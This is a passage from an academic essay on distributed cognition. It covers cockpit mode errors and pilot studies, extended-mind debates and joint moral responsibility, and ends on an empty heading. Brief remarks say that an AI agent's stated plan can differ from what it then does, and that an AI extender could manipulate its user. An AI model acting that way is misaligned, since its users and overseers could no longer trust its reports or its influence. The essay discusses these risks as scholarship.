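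Over six years, Hutchins watched more than 100 flights from inside airline cockpits. He held a commercial pilot's licence, and he also used airline manuals, interviews and recordings of crews in simulators. He calls his account "somewhat stylized" because he thought the technical detail of real episodes would overwhelm readers who aren't pilots. It describes what nearly every crew does on nearly every flight. He never saw a crew fail to work out and set the speeds, so his observations contain little about how this arrangement breaks down.

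### When the setting changes the meaning

Unlike a speed bug, which stays where a pilot puts it, the automation in newer cockpits could change what it was doing without an immediate command. At its centre was the flight management system, a computer that could fly a programmed route from shortly after take-off until landing. Pilots could instruct it by turning knobs and pressing buttons on a control panel, for example to set a new altitude, or by typing a whole route into a keyboard unit whose small screen showed one page of data at a time. The system had many modes, settings that determined its goal and its method of achieving it.

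A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. One seems to have contributed to an airliner crash near Strasbourg in 1992. According to Woods and colleagues, the pilot appears to have entered "33" for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At an assumed ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended almost four times as fast as intended.

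Woods and colleagues treat mode error as a breakdown of the human-machine system because the pilot's intention was reasonable and the computer carried out its instruction. The error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same input can have different effects depending on the mode.

Researchers first described mode errors in devices such as word processors, which did nothing until someone pressed a key. Cockpit automation could also change modes without the pilot directly selecting a new one. In the 1990 crash at Bangalore, the automation was in a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pitching its nose up or down. Woods and colleagues list at least five ways into this mode. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. The pilot may not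 have known the aircraft was that close, and so had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew realised what had happened about ten seconds before impact, when it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### Surveys, training sessions and a simulated flight

Accidents like these could be isolated cases. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) combined three kinds of study of the Boeing 737-300 to find out how common the underlying confusion was.

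Of 887 pilots at one airline who were sent a questionnaire, 135 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and nearly half agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Because only 15 per cent replied, pilots who had had trouble may be overrepresented. Such ratings may also be a poor measure of pilots' own experience with automation. *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, which partly repeated an earlier survey of this kind at American Airlines, found that pilots' attitudes to automation depended only slightly on their hands-on experience and more on beliefs that pilots shared.

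The incidents pilots described are more informative than the ratings. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew did not change the cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have started, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. Once the pilots worked out what was wrong and started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

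Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft over fifteen training sessions. The pilots soon mastered the standard procedures. In later sessions they mostly struggled with how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the automatic throttles do during take-off but couldn't apply this when a take-off went wrong, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge.

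In the third study, twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers designed the flight around the problems they had already found, and an instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern.

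The pilots did much worse on the unusual tasks. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot must disconnect the automatic throttles. Sixteen of the twenty pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

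Later, while the aircraft followed the radio beams that guide it down to the runway, the researchers asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode, as a crew might have to do to avoid a collision. Only three pilots could name all three ways, and fourteen suggested at least one that would not have worked. Then the simulator cut off the beam that gives the angle of descent. The main sign was that some symbols vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice.

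Experience helped with some things. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode that would pursue a new target they had entered, compared with only two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots had some of the same gaps in their knowledge as the trainees and hadn't known about them. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could get by for years on the few modes they knew well, because the situations that required the others seldom came up. Bainbridge had described a similar loss of practice among operators of industrial plants.

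These results don't show how often airline crews make such mistakes. The researchers picked situations that were likely to cause trouble, and for the abandoned take-off the pilots only described what they would do. The study also tested one pilot at a time, while an ordinary crew has a second pilot who might remember the throttles. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a pilot and the automation work together than of how reliable the whole cockpit is. They are still good evidence that the pilots' understanding of the automation had gaps that their everyday flying had not revealed.

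### How design moves information around

Better training would presumably have closed some of those gaps. Hutchins (1999), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, agrees that training needed improvement but attributes much of the difficulty to the interface. A pilot must check which mode the system is in on a different display from the one with the buttons. The pilot may also have to consult two pages on the keyboard unit to find the mode's targets, and even then it can be hard to work out what the aircraft will do. Adding thrust, for instance, makes the aircraft descend faster in one mode and more slowly in another.

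The layout also affects what the pilots know about each other's work. Captains complained that they had trouble supervising their first officers' programming because each pilot has a separate keyboard unit that is hard to see from the other seat.

Hutchins's favourite example of good design is the "green arc" on Boeing's map display, which shows where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude if it keeps descending at its present rate. Suppose a crew must lose 10,000 feet before reaching a point 30 nautical miles ahead, at a ground speed of 300 knots. Without the arc, a pilot divides 30 by 300 to get a tenth of an hour, or six minutes, then 10,000 by six to get a descent rate of about 1,670 feet per minute. With it, the pilot adjusts the descent until the arc falls just short of the point on the map. Both pilots have the arc on their displays, so the one who isn't flying can follow the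 descent too.

Procedures can also change the flow of information. In the late 1980s, a major airline tried to keep aircraft from straying from their assigned altitudes by having the pilot who set a new altitude announce it and keep pointing at the figure until the other pilot read it aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the number of opportunities to catch an error from four to eight. He doesn't report how many errors it prevented, and the added checks would be less useful than the count suggests if they all relied on the same wrong number.

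Hutchins also criticises the vertical airspeed tapes that were replacing round dials. Pilots can tell from a needle's position, even out of the corner of the eye, whether the aircraft is fast or slow, but they have to look straight at a tape and read the number. Pilots also lost the regions they had learned to see between the speed bugs on the dial. Hutchins built a prototype display that put the modes, their targets and the full range of safe speeds in one place. The design follows sensibly from his diagnosis, but he gives no trial results to show that pilots made fewer mode errors with it.

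### Sharp end and blunt end

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, called people who work directly with a hazardous process, such as pilots and surgeons, the "sharp end" of a system. At the "blunt end" are the managers, designers, regulators and suppliers whose decisions affect what the sharp end has to work with. When a captain failed to see an entry, the blunt end included the people who had decided where to put the keyboard units. Woods and colleagues adopted the terms and argued that errors at the sharp end often have causes at the blunt end.

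While Sarter and Woods were surveying pilots, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use, and they didn't all accept data in the same format. Pilots sent in 54 reports of entries that the computer had rejected. This often happened when they were short of time, and the message "Invalid Entry" didn't tell them what format to use. In some cases the delay contributed to an aircraft missing its assigned altitude. Someone who looked only at the cockpit would record a typing mistake by the pilot, even though the pilot hadn't chosen to have three versions in use.

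How to train pilots is another blunt-end decision. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report that airlines were under commercial pressure to shorten training. The airlines tended to use improved training methods to bring pilots to the same standard in less time. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a set of basic modes in the classroom and picked up the rest while flying passengers.

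Designers often answered that the equipment had performed as designed and that the crew had behaved erratically. They also replied that they had to keep new aircraft compatible with older ones and supply what customers ordered, and these replies deserve more sympathy.

Blaming the managers and designers at the "blunt end" of a system can be as lazy as blaming the pilot. Woods and colleagues begin their book with a parable in which an operator enters the wrong number and a machine blows up. Some enlightened people blame the managers and designers, who protest that they had deadlines and budgets and couldn't have known, and the enlightened people have no good answer. An investigator has to weigh each of the designers' excuses separately, as with the excuses of the officers on the Vincennes.

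Woods and colleagues suggest judging practitioners by asking what others with similar training would have done in the same situation. After the Strasbourg crash, people in the industry pointed to earlier incidents in which crews had made similar mode errors. In at least one, a warning that the aircraft was too close to the ground had prompted the crew to climb away. If several competent crews make the same mistake, the last of them is harder to blame for carelessness. Blaming a manufacturer or airline may also become easier, but only if someone there knew or should have known about the earlier incidents.

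### Automation as a team player

Woods and Sarter see many of these accidents as failures of coordination between the crew and a machine that was powerful, often silent, and hard to direct when time was short. They reject the choice between blaming human error and blaming too much automation, and want designers to make automation "a team player".

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and three colleagues set out what that would require. The members of a team must agree, at least tacitly, to work together and to prevent breakdowns in coordination. They must be able to predict one another's actions reasonably well and redirect one another as circumstances change. They must also maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share.

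Pilots could predict what the 737-300's automation would do on a routine flight, but often not in less familiar situations. In the simulator study, only five of the twenty pilots named both of the important mode indications when asked which ones would appear during take-off. An engineer with the documentation could have worked out the answer, because the computer followed fixed rules, but a team member has to be predictable to colleagues who are busy with other tasks. Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them little feedback. The computer was even worse at predicting what pilots wanted, since it had no way of detecting that a pilot who selected a lower altitude didn't want the engines at idle.

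Pilots could direct the automation, but not always quickly. One crew in the survey received an instruction to stop descending and turn while the aircraft was in approach mode. They tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. Being able to switch automation off is a valuable safeguard, but automation is hard to work with when that is the only way to control it.

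Common ground between pilots and the automation was even weaker. Hutchins points out in his 1999 paper that silence between two pilots can be informative. If the one who handles the radio doesn't answer a controller, the other knows that something is wrong, because each knows what the other expects. Pilots couldn't draw that kind of conclusion when the automation was silent, because it might have been working normally or it might have just changed modes.

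The requirement of an agreement fits a machine least well, because a flight management system can't commit itself to anything. Its designers can make it behave in some ways as if it had made a commitment, for example by having it warn the pilots before it hands back control. That would serve an engineer's purposes, but philosophers who hold that acting together requires shared intentions would want more.

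Today's AI agents accept instructions in ordinary language and can describe their plans, which makes them easier to direct than a system whose users must find the right page on a small screen. But this doesn't establish that they meet the other conditions. A described plan is another representation, and it can differ from what the system goes on to do, as the valve light at Three Mile Island differed from the valve's actual position. These agents also carry out long series of steps without further instructions, one of the circumstances in which cockpit automation surprised its users. Researchers could test the agents' predictability much as Sarter and Woods tested the autopilot's, by stopping experienced users partway through a task, asking what the system will do next, and comparing their answers with what it does.

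## The dispute over whether the whole system thinks, 1998 to 2025

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that for some people, writing something down and looking it up is a way of remembering it. Their argument could be used to answer a sceptic who objects to Hutchins's claim that a cockpit remembers its speeds by saying that the pilots only write numbers down and look them up. It concerns one person and one tool, but it matters for crews and control rooms because it is the best-known argument that thinking can happen outside a head, and because they cite Hutchins's research in support of it.

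### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with a task from the computer game Tetris, whose players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape mentally or press a button that turns it on the screen. They cite calculations by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head but about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it does some of the work of thinking. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes at the computer's speed. They see no good reason to call the implant's work cognitive but not the button's, when the main difference is that one happens inside the skull and the other outside it.

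The parity principle is the general rule that a part of the world is part of the cognitive process when it does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head.

Someone could accept this about processing and still hold that beliefs stay in the head. Clark and Chalmers therefore add the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. His counterpart Inga remembers the address. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he checked his notebook. They reject the alternative, that Otto believes only that the museum is at whatever address is in his notebook, because it adds a pointless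 step to the explanation of nearly everything he does. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if nothing else about him were different.

They list four features that make the notebook a good case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

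Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether someone must have accepted a belief in the past to hold it now, since people might pick up some beliefs without noticing. Clark later called the conditions "glue and trust". The conditions do not require a fast connection. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain, and say that Lucy still believes what she can recall without a struggle.

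### The pencil and the neuron

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at Clark's expense: Why did the pencil think that two and two make four? Because it was coupled to the mathematician.

Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of sliding from "this object is connected to a thinker" to "this object is part of the thinker's mind". The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are connected to the muscle, but they aren't part of it. Adams and Aizawa say that to decide whether something belongs to a mind, one has to examine its own nature, which requires a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They admit that psychologists have no settled theory. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process, which scientists have so far found only in brains, and that these processes involve meanings that don't derive from convention. The words in Otto's notebook,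 unlike the activity in his brain, get their meaning from conventions that English speakers share. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend into a tool, but they think the evidence is against this actually happening.

Some of that evidence is out of date. To show that brains and devices process information differently, they listed things that brains could do and common devices could not: use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars. Machines now do all three, so the list no longer shows that brains and computers work on different principles, though they still may. The argument from meaning has held up better, at least for notebooks, because progress in engineering has not changed how ink gets its meaning.

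Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a pencil's inability to think by itself is no evidence that it can't be part of something that thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex is part of the monkey's visual system and may help it see a spiral, though it would be crazy to say that the neuron thinks there is a spiral. Clark added that he and Chalmers never claimed that just any connection would do, which is why they spent most of their paper on the conditions that Otto's notebook meets.

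Clark answers the point about meaning with imaginary Martians who can store exact pictures of pages they have seen and read them later. The stored pages contain only conventional writing, yet most people would count them as part of a Martian's memory. When Otto reads an entry, his brain supplies whatever non-conventional meaning the process needs, and Clark sees no reason why every part of the process must supply it too.

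Adams and Aizawa are right that connecting an object to a thinker does not by itself show that the object is part of the thinking. Clark's argument about Otto still seems stronger, because a part can lack properties that the whole has. But his reply assumes that the monkey and Otto already have minds, to which the neuron or the notebook can belong. A ship's crew already contains many minds, and the dispute is over whether the crew as a whole has another.

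In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also clear Clark of the fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads across a connected system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for its "semantic activity", presumably its use of representations to stand for things. This condition would be hard for a crew to meet. On the Palau, the plotter rechecked the bearings when the triangles on the chart grew, and it is difficult to identify any further effort made by the team as a whole.

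### Depending on a tool

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert prefers embedded cognition, the theory that thinking depends heavily, and in surprising ways, on tools and surroundings but does not include them. In his example, a man wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. He doesn't need to compare everything he sees with a detailed memory of the friend's appearance, because he can just look for something alive. A psychologist who ignored the room would credit him with far more mental work than he does, but that doesn't make the room part of his mind. Similarly, a historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without studying the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

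Rupert can therefore agree with Hutchins that researchers should study the whole bridge, and still deny that the bridge thinks. Blomberg draws a similar lesson from a study of a London Underground control room, where two staff members watched each other and acted in ways that let the other see what they were doing. He thinks cognitive scientists should study how people do this, but he doesn't think it makes the control room itself something for them to explain.

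Rupert's sharpest objection is that Clark and Chalmers's conditions give Otto too many beliefs. Otto can always ring directory assistance, he reaches it easily, and he trusts what the operator tells him. If that is enough for belief, he already believes the correct number of every person listed, which is absurd. Clark and Chalmers can avoid this by requiring that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past. But conscious acceptance happens inside Otto's head, so what happens there would decide what counts as his belief, and it becomes more natural to say that his mind uses the notebook than that the notebook is part of his mind. When two theories explain the facts equally well, Rupert recommends the one that changes less of what we already think.

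The objection has become stronger now that most people carry a search engine. Clark and Chalmers partly anticipated this, since they expected the internet to fail their conditions for most people. Requiring past acceptance still seems their best option, and it creates a smaller problem than Rupert suggests. Otto's brain could have a special role in forming a belief even if he also keeps that belief in his notebook.

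Rupert also argues that notebooks and internal memory are too different for psychologists to treat as one kind of thing. Nobody could hold a normal conversation while writing down everything said and leafing back through the pages. But this shows only that a notebook is a bad substitute for the memory people use in conversation, whereas Otto uses his to store addresses.

### From Otto to the crew

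If a mind can extend into a notebook, a thinking crew may be a larger case of the same thing. Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) take this approach in *Recognizing group cognition*. They look at particular abilities, such as solving problems and remembering, instead of defining cognition in general, and they think researchers can properly ascribe these abilities to groups.

Blomberg doubts that the extended mind leads there. He finds four separate claims in distributed cognition:

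- **Ethnography:** cognitive scientists have a poor idea of what minds are for, and fieldwork can give them a better one.
- **Computation:** people and their tools together form a computational system, which cognitive scientists should study as a unit.
- **Extension:** a person's cognitive processes can include things outside the body.
- **Agency:** such a system can have a form of agency, with memory, perception and reasoning of its own.

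Whether a person's mind extends beyond the skull and whether a group has agency are independent questions. Otto's mind could include his notebook even if no group ever had a thought, and a group could think even if no member's mind extended beyond the skull.

Blomberg then asks whether the crew would count as one system under the usual test for extension. That test, from the philosopher John Haugeland, looks at how much information passes between things. The parts of a single component exchange a lot of information in ways that are hard to specify, while separate components communicate through narrow, well-defined channels. Hutchins draws his boundaries in much the same way. For the crew to be one component, the links inside it would have to be richer than its links to the outside world.

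The telephone circuit is an obvious problem because it carries so little information. A bearing is one of 360 whole numbers, or about 8.5 bits, so the three bearings for a fix total roughly 25 bits every three minutes. A bearing taker sees far more than that in one glance through the alidade. By this test, the bearing taker and the alidade are a better candidate for a single system than the bearing taker and the plotter. Hutchins says something close to this when he describes the scale and hairline as joining the bearing taker's "functional system" for as long as the reading lasts.

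Clark rejects the amount of information as the test, so this doesn't settle the matter for him, and Lucy's poor memory link suggests why he rejects it. He looks instead for processes inside and outside the body that have come to fit closely together through learning and practice. A skilled user may stop noticing the tool. Blomberg allows that a well-drilled crew might fit together just as closely. But appealing to the crew's own experience of its instruments would mean claiming that crews have experiences, and Blomberg isn't sure how much a close fit counts without such experience.

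The conditions of glue and trust don't suit a crew either. Toon (2014), in *Friends at last?*, observes that the plotter can't always reach the bearing takers directly and sometimes questions what they tell him. Seifert and Hutchins found that navigation teams corrected nearly all their errors because members checked one another's work, so a crew that met the trust condition would probably navigate worse.

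Even if the plotter did trust his colleagues as Otto trusts his notebook, this would only extend the plotter. Clark and Chalmers's examples of minds that extend into other people are a spouse who remembers things for the other and a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. In each case the belief belongs to one person. They conclude that Otto himself extends into his notebook, and that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. That would give Otto a stronger complaint against someone who stole his notebook, but it would not create a second agent.

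*Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, by the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, more directly challenges the case that groups think. Ludwig argues that when people say a team solved a problem, they need only mean that several agents brought about one outcome, even if none could have done it alone. This seems right about how people talk, but it doesn't rule out group agents for which there is other evidence.

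Blomberg reports that Rupert thinks evidence that a group has mental states must at least show that the representations passed around the group are its own mental representations, and not just public signs that prompt thoughts in its members. A bearing spoken over a telephone, for example, looks very much like a public sign. Rupert's *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019) treats whether courts, companies and unions have mental states as a question for the philosophy of science.

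Blomberg tentatively suggests looking for representations that guide what the whole system does but that no member uses as representations. The Palau seems to have had few of these, since somebody read or heard nearly every number. Modern equipment has many, but so does a pocket calculator, whose internal states mean nothing to the person pressing the keys. Because such representations are so easy to find, they might be a sign of system agency only if other evidence also supported it.

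### The Hubble telescope

Ronald Giere argued that large systems can be cognitive without being agents. His main example was the Hubble Space Telescope. Its pictures depend on detectors, computers in orbit and on the ground, relay satellites and a large staff, and no group of people could produce them without the equipment. Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, describes the arrangement as a hybrid because the telescope is a physical system, much of the processing is computation, and the astronomers who interpret the pictures belong to a human culture. Giere (2006) holds that the people are the only sources of agency in such a system, a view that also conflicts with Hanson's idea of joint responsibility.

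A smaller example shows why he drew the line there. Someone with a computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers much faster than she could alone. It makes sense to credit the pair with the multiplication, but it would be very odd to say the pair regrets forgetting the answer.

Hutchins draws no such line and applies the language of the mind literally to groups. He argues that engineers modelled the computer on organised human work and psychologists then modelled the mind on the computer, so the vocabulary suited groups before it suited individual minds. This is a good defence of saying that a crew computes, but a weaker one of saying that it "knows" or "remembers", because people used those words about one another long before anyone built a computer.

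The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who studied laboratories, argued in a 1999 book that in high-energy physics the experiment itself replaces the individual scientist as the one who knows, although in molecular biology the individual keeps that role. Her view addresses a real difficulty, because a physicist on a very large experiment can't personally vouch for all of it. Giere answers that scientists can know things collectively in the ordinary sense, as a committee might, so there is no need to treat the experiment as a knower too.

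A drawback of Giere's position is that it defines a cognitive system broadly, as one that produces knowledge. Toon notes that this definition includes even a distant galaxy whose gravity bends light towards the telescope.

Another of Toon's observations, though, supports Giere on agency. Some sailors on the Palau worked as "phone talkers", who held each message until its recipient could listen. Hutchins calls them information buffers, and Toon points out that a silicon circuit could do the same job. The computation would be the same, but one fewer person could be held responsible for a lost message, so no one can work out who is responsible from a description that treats the sailor and the circuit as equivalent.

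Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argues that Giere's compromise collapses into the traditional view that only individuals think. He breaks the telescope's overall function, Φ, into steps:

Φ (produce knowledge): φ₁ (capture data) → φ₂ (send it to Earth) → φ₃ (put it in a form people can use) → φ₄ (turn data into knowledge)

When engineers analyse a system this way, they assume that no single part performs the function of the whole. The parts of a watch don't keep time, for example. But if only people can know things, φ₄ takes place in the astronomer, and φ₄ already *is* the production of knowledge. Vaesen concludes that there are really two systems:

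(telescope: φ₁ → φ₂ → φ₃) → (scientist: φ₄)

Giere wanted to replace the picture in which the telescope produces data and the scientist produces knowledge. But Vaesen argues that, on Giere's assumptions, even if the equipment wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, there would be no knowledge until a scientist approved it.

One could object that the scientist's knowledge depends on the telescope as well as on her. Hubble's main mirror had the wrong shape, which blurred its pictures until astronauts fitted corrective optics in December 1993. Before then, the astronomers reasoned just as well but could find out less. Vaesen replies to this kind of objection that thinking also depends on food and sunlight without including them. Like Rupert, he prefers the more conservative theory when two explain equally well.

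Vaesen's argument succeeds against Giere because Giere defines the system by its output and then reserves that output for people. It has much less force against Hutchins. If the navigation team's function is to bring the ship safely into port, no member performs that function alone, and the system doesn't split in two. Vaesen also asks defenders of distributed cognition to show what it explains that the traditional approach can't. For ships, research on how teams catch errors is a fair start, though it supports only the claim that the team processes information. Giere and Vaesen agree that it is the people who act, and they disagree largely about the word "cognitive".

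### A biological centre

Clark and Hutchins disagree about what holds a cognitive system together, though they are often taken for allies. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's 2008 view that human cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". On this view, tools may be part of the system, but a living body, and above all its brain, remains the most active part. Hutchins thinks that cultural practices also organise thinking, and that what one brain does can often be understood only as part of a network of people who share those practices.

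Kiverstein and Newsome (2012), in *Socially distributed cognitive agency*, trace the dispute to a disagreement about how brains relate to culture. They read Clark as holding that culture affects how brains work, and Hutchins as holding that culture is part of what thinking consists of. For example, a ship's plotter can use the three-minute rule to read the ship's speed off a scale. On Clark's view, the plotter's brain has learned to exploit a tool, whereas on Hutchins's view the brain, the scale and the inherited rule do the calculation together, and nothing in the calculation itself gives the brain a central role.

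The Palau case partly supports both Hutchins and Clark. The plotter was at the centre of discovering the missing correction, but the new division of labour had nobody at its centre, so Hutchins is right that organised thinking can arise without one. But Clark's centre gives a plain answer to who did something, and a theorist who does without a centre has to find another answer or say that nobody did it.

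*Extended Cognition and the Internet* suggests that a machine could be at the centre of a cognitive system, with people as the resources that extend it. If such a system needs no living body at its centre, a person could serve a machine as Otto's notebook serves Otto. Woods had described something similar in engineering in 1985, when he complained that designers of expert systems were using people to fetch data for the machine.

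### Generative AI

Clark applied his view to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that as people work with AI more often, they should remember that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that freely take in non-biological resources. He thinks this should change how people see the technology's threats and promises. Rupert could agree with nearly all of this if he read "take in" as "use", so the practical advice doesn't depend on who is right about Otto.

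*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) disputes that a language model extends its user's mind, concluding that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people should check what a language model tells them, because it can be confidently wrong. The paper also identifies accepting a machine's output without enough checking, known as automation bias, as the main way in which teams of people and AI fail. A language model would thus come closest to meeting Clark and Chalmers's conditions when its user carelessly accepted its output.

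The objection is good, and the condition of past acceptance strengthens it. Otto accepted his entries before writing them down, whereas a model's answer is usually new to the person reading it, like a number from directory assistance. The verdict could differ for a model that someone uses mainly to search their own notes, since Clark and Chalmers allowed that certain files on a person's computer might qualify, though the internet would not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that Clark, with Smart and Clowes, has compared the extended mind with language models that look up documents before answering. In that comparison, the model seems to be in Otto's position, with the documents as its notebook.

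Clark could also drop the requirement that people accept the information automatically, since they sometimes doubt their own memories. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* favours Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 2019 concept of "AI extenders", which already omits this requirement. Unlike a notebook, an AI extender is capable and adapts to its user. The user's own ability may therefore fade, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, and the extender could be used to manipulate the person who relies on it.

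Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place generative AI somewhere between a tool that carries out a person's intention and an extension of the person's mind. They call its use "midtended" cognition because the process that shapes the result may be partly human and partly artificial. A writer might ask a model to continue a paragraph and keep a sentence whose point had never occurred to her. She can still be held responsible for the sentence because she read it and chose to keep it.

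## Philosophers on shared moral agency and joint responsibility, 2005 to 2025

Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers, who work on the ethics of computing, argued in 2005 that when an act takes a user, a designer and a computer system to carry out, their contributions often can't be separated. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, quotes their claim that handing tasks to computers combines human and machine behaviour in a way that makes it "impossible to disaggregate in ascribing moral responsibility". The separation is easier when a writer keeps a sentence that a language model suggested, because one can tell what the program did and what she did.

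People rarely need to divide an outcome into shares to assign blame. Nobody could say how much of a weather forecast comes from the forecaster and how much from the computer, and no inquiry could have worked out what percentage of the Vincennes's mistake was due to its displays. But one can still judge each of the ship's officers by what he could have known and done.

For some machines, nobody may have been able to know or do enough to be held responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andreas Matthias's argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing because, as people lose direct control over complex machines, it becomes less fair to hold anyone responsible for what the machines do. One way to close such a gap is to let more kinds of things be responsible, as Hanson proposed.

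### Hanson's argument

In *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, Hanson (2008) treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. He opposes moral individualism, the view that only individual human beings can be morally responsible. He made a second attempt a year later, starting from the question of who or what carries out an act and drawing on Hutchins and Clark for the idea that the answer can include tools.

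One of Hanson's examples is Eurotransplant, an organisation that matches donated organs with patients in several European countries. Its computers rank the patients by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance among the countries. Hanson reports that this system is generally thought to serve justice and efficiency better than the earlier procedures, which relied entirely on human judgement. He asks whether the programmers and users alone are responsible for the rankings, or whether the databases, hardware and software share it.

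The other example is simpler. A toddler has fallen into a well. One rescuer goes down with a rope round her waist and takes hold of the child, and her partner pulls them both up. Hanson's argument about the rescue runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out.
2. If an act requires several people and things, the subject that carried it out consists of all of them.
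3. The rescue required two people and a rope.
4. So the subject that carried out the rescue consists of two people and a rope.
5. So moral responsibility for the rescue lies with the two people and the rope together.

By the same reasoning, Eurotransplant's computers would be part of a responsible whole. So would the car in Hanson's third case, a murder in which one conspirator provokes the victim into chasing him into the street and the other runs the victim over.

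Hanson agrees with moral individualists that responsibility requires awareness of consequences and freedom of choice, and that only the people have these. He never says that the rope or the car is responsible by itself. But he adds that someone can be responsible for a deed only if it has been done. The people and the rope did it together, so he concludes that the responsibility should not be limited to any part of the whole.

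### From "necessary for the act" to "responsible for the act"

The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2. The murder required the victim at least as much as it required the car, so premise 2 implies that the victim is part of the subject that committed the murder and shares responsibility for it. It also implies that the toddler is one of the rescuers.

Hanson could reply that the subject includes only those who help bring the act about, not those it happens to. That would not exclude the victim, who helped bring it about by running into the street, whereas the rope did nothing until people tied it and pulled. Counting only the things people use to carry out their plans would keep the rope and leave out the victim. But then people's intentions would decide what belongs to the subject, and it is hard to see why responsibility should spread from the people who have them to the things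 they use.

In a footnote, Hanson concedes that the subjects in his examples strictly also include things such as petrol, the weather and the condition of the road. He would disregard some contributors, such as the make of the car, because they make little difference, and others, such as gravity and oxygen, because they are always there. Similarly, a fire investigator names the faulty wiring as the cause and not the oxygen in the room. But the car's tyres would have had no grip without gravity, so gravity was as necessary to the murder as the car was. Petrol was necessary too, and neither of Hanson's reasons for disregarding a contributor applies to it. Necessity therefore can't be what makes something part of the responsible subject. Hanson's actual test seems to be whether a contributor stands out, which depends on who is looking. That may be good enough for explaining an event, but it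 is a poor basis for assigning blame.

He might not mind, since he thinks the subject is a social construct anyway. He cites Confucian and Buddhist writers who understand persons through their relationships, and Erich Fromm's view that medieval people did not yet think of themselves as individuals. These examples show that people can draw the subject's boundary elsewhere, but not that they should. One of his examples, a joke Abraham Lincoln told, even counts against his view. A soldier says he has a brave heart but his cowardly legs keep running away with it, and the joke works because nobody accepts this excuse.

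Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, had objected to the same step in Hanson's first article. He argues that even someone who judges morality by consequences need not hold an object morally responsible because the outcome could not have happened without it, and that there are good evolutionary and contemporary reasons not to. Hanson can answer that he assigns responsibility to the whole and not to the object, but this doesn't repair the inference, since a debt could not exist without a lender either, and the lender does not jointly owe the money with the borrower.

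*Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) asks whether a wider entity could be responsible in addition to the individuals or in place of them. If Hanson meant "in place of", the driver in the murder could say that he was not responsible. Hanson clearly doesn't want this, since he says that everyone would hold both conspirators responsible. If he meant "in addition to", the conspirators are as guilty as before, and it is unclear what anyone should do differently about the car.

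### Computers, presidents and tightropes

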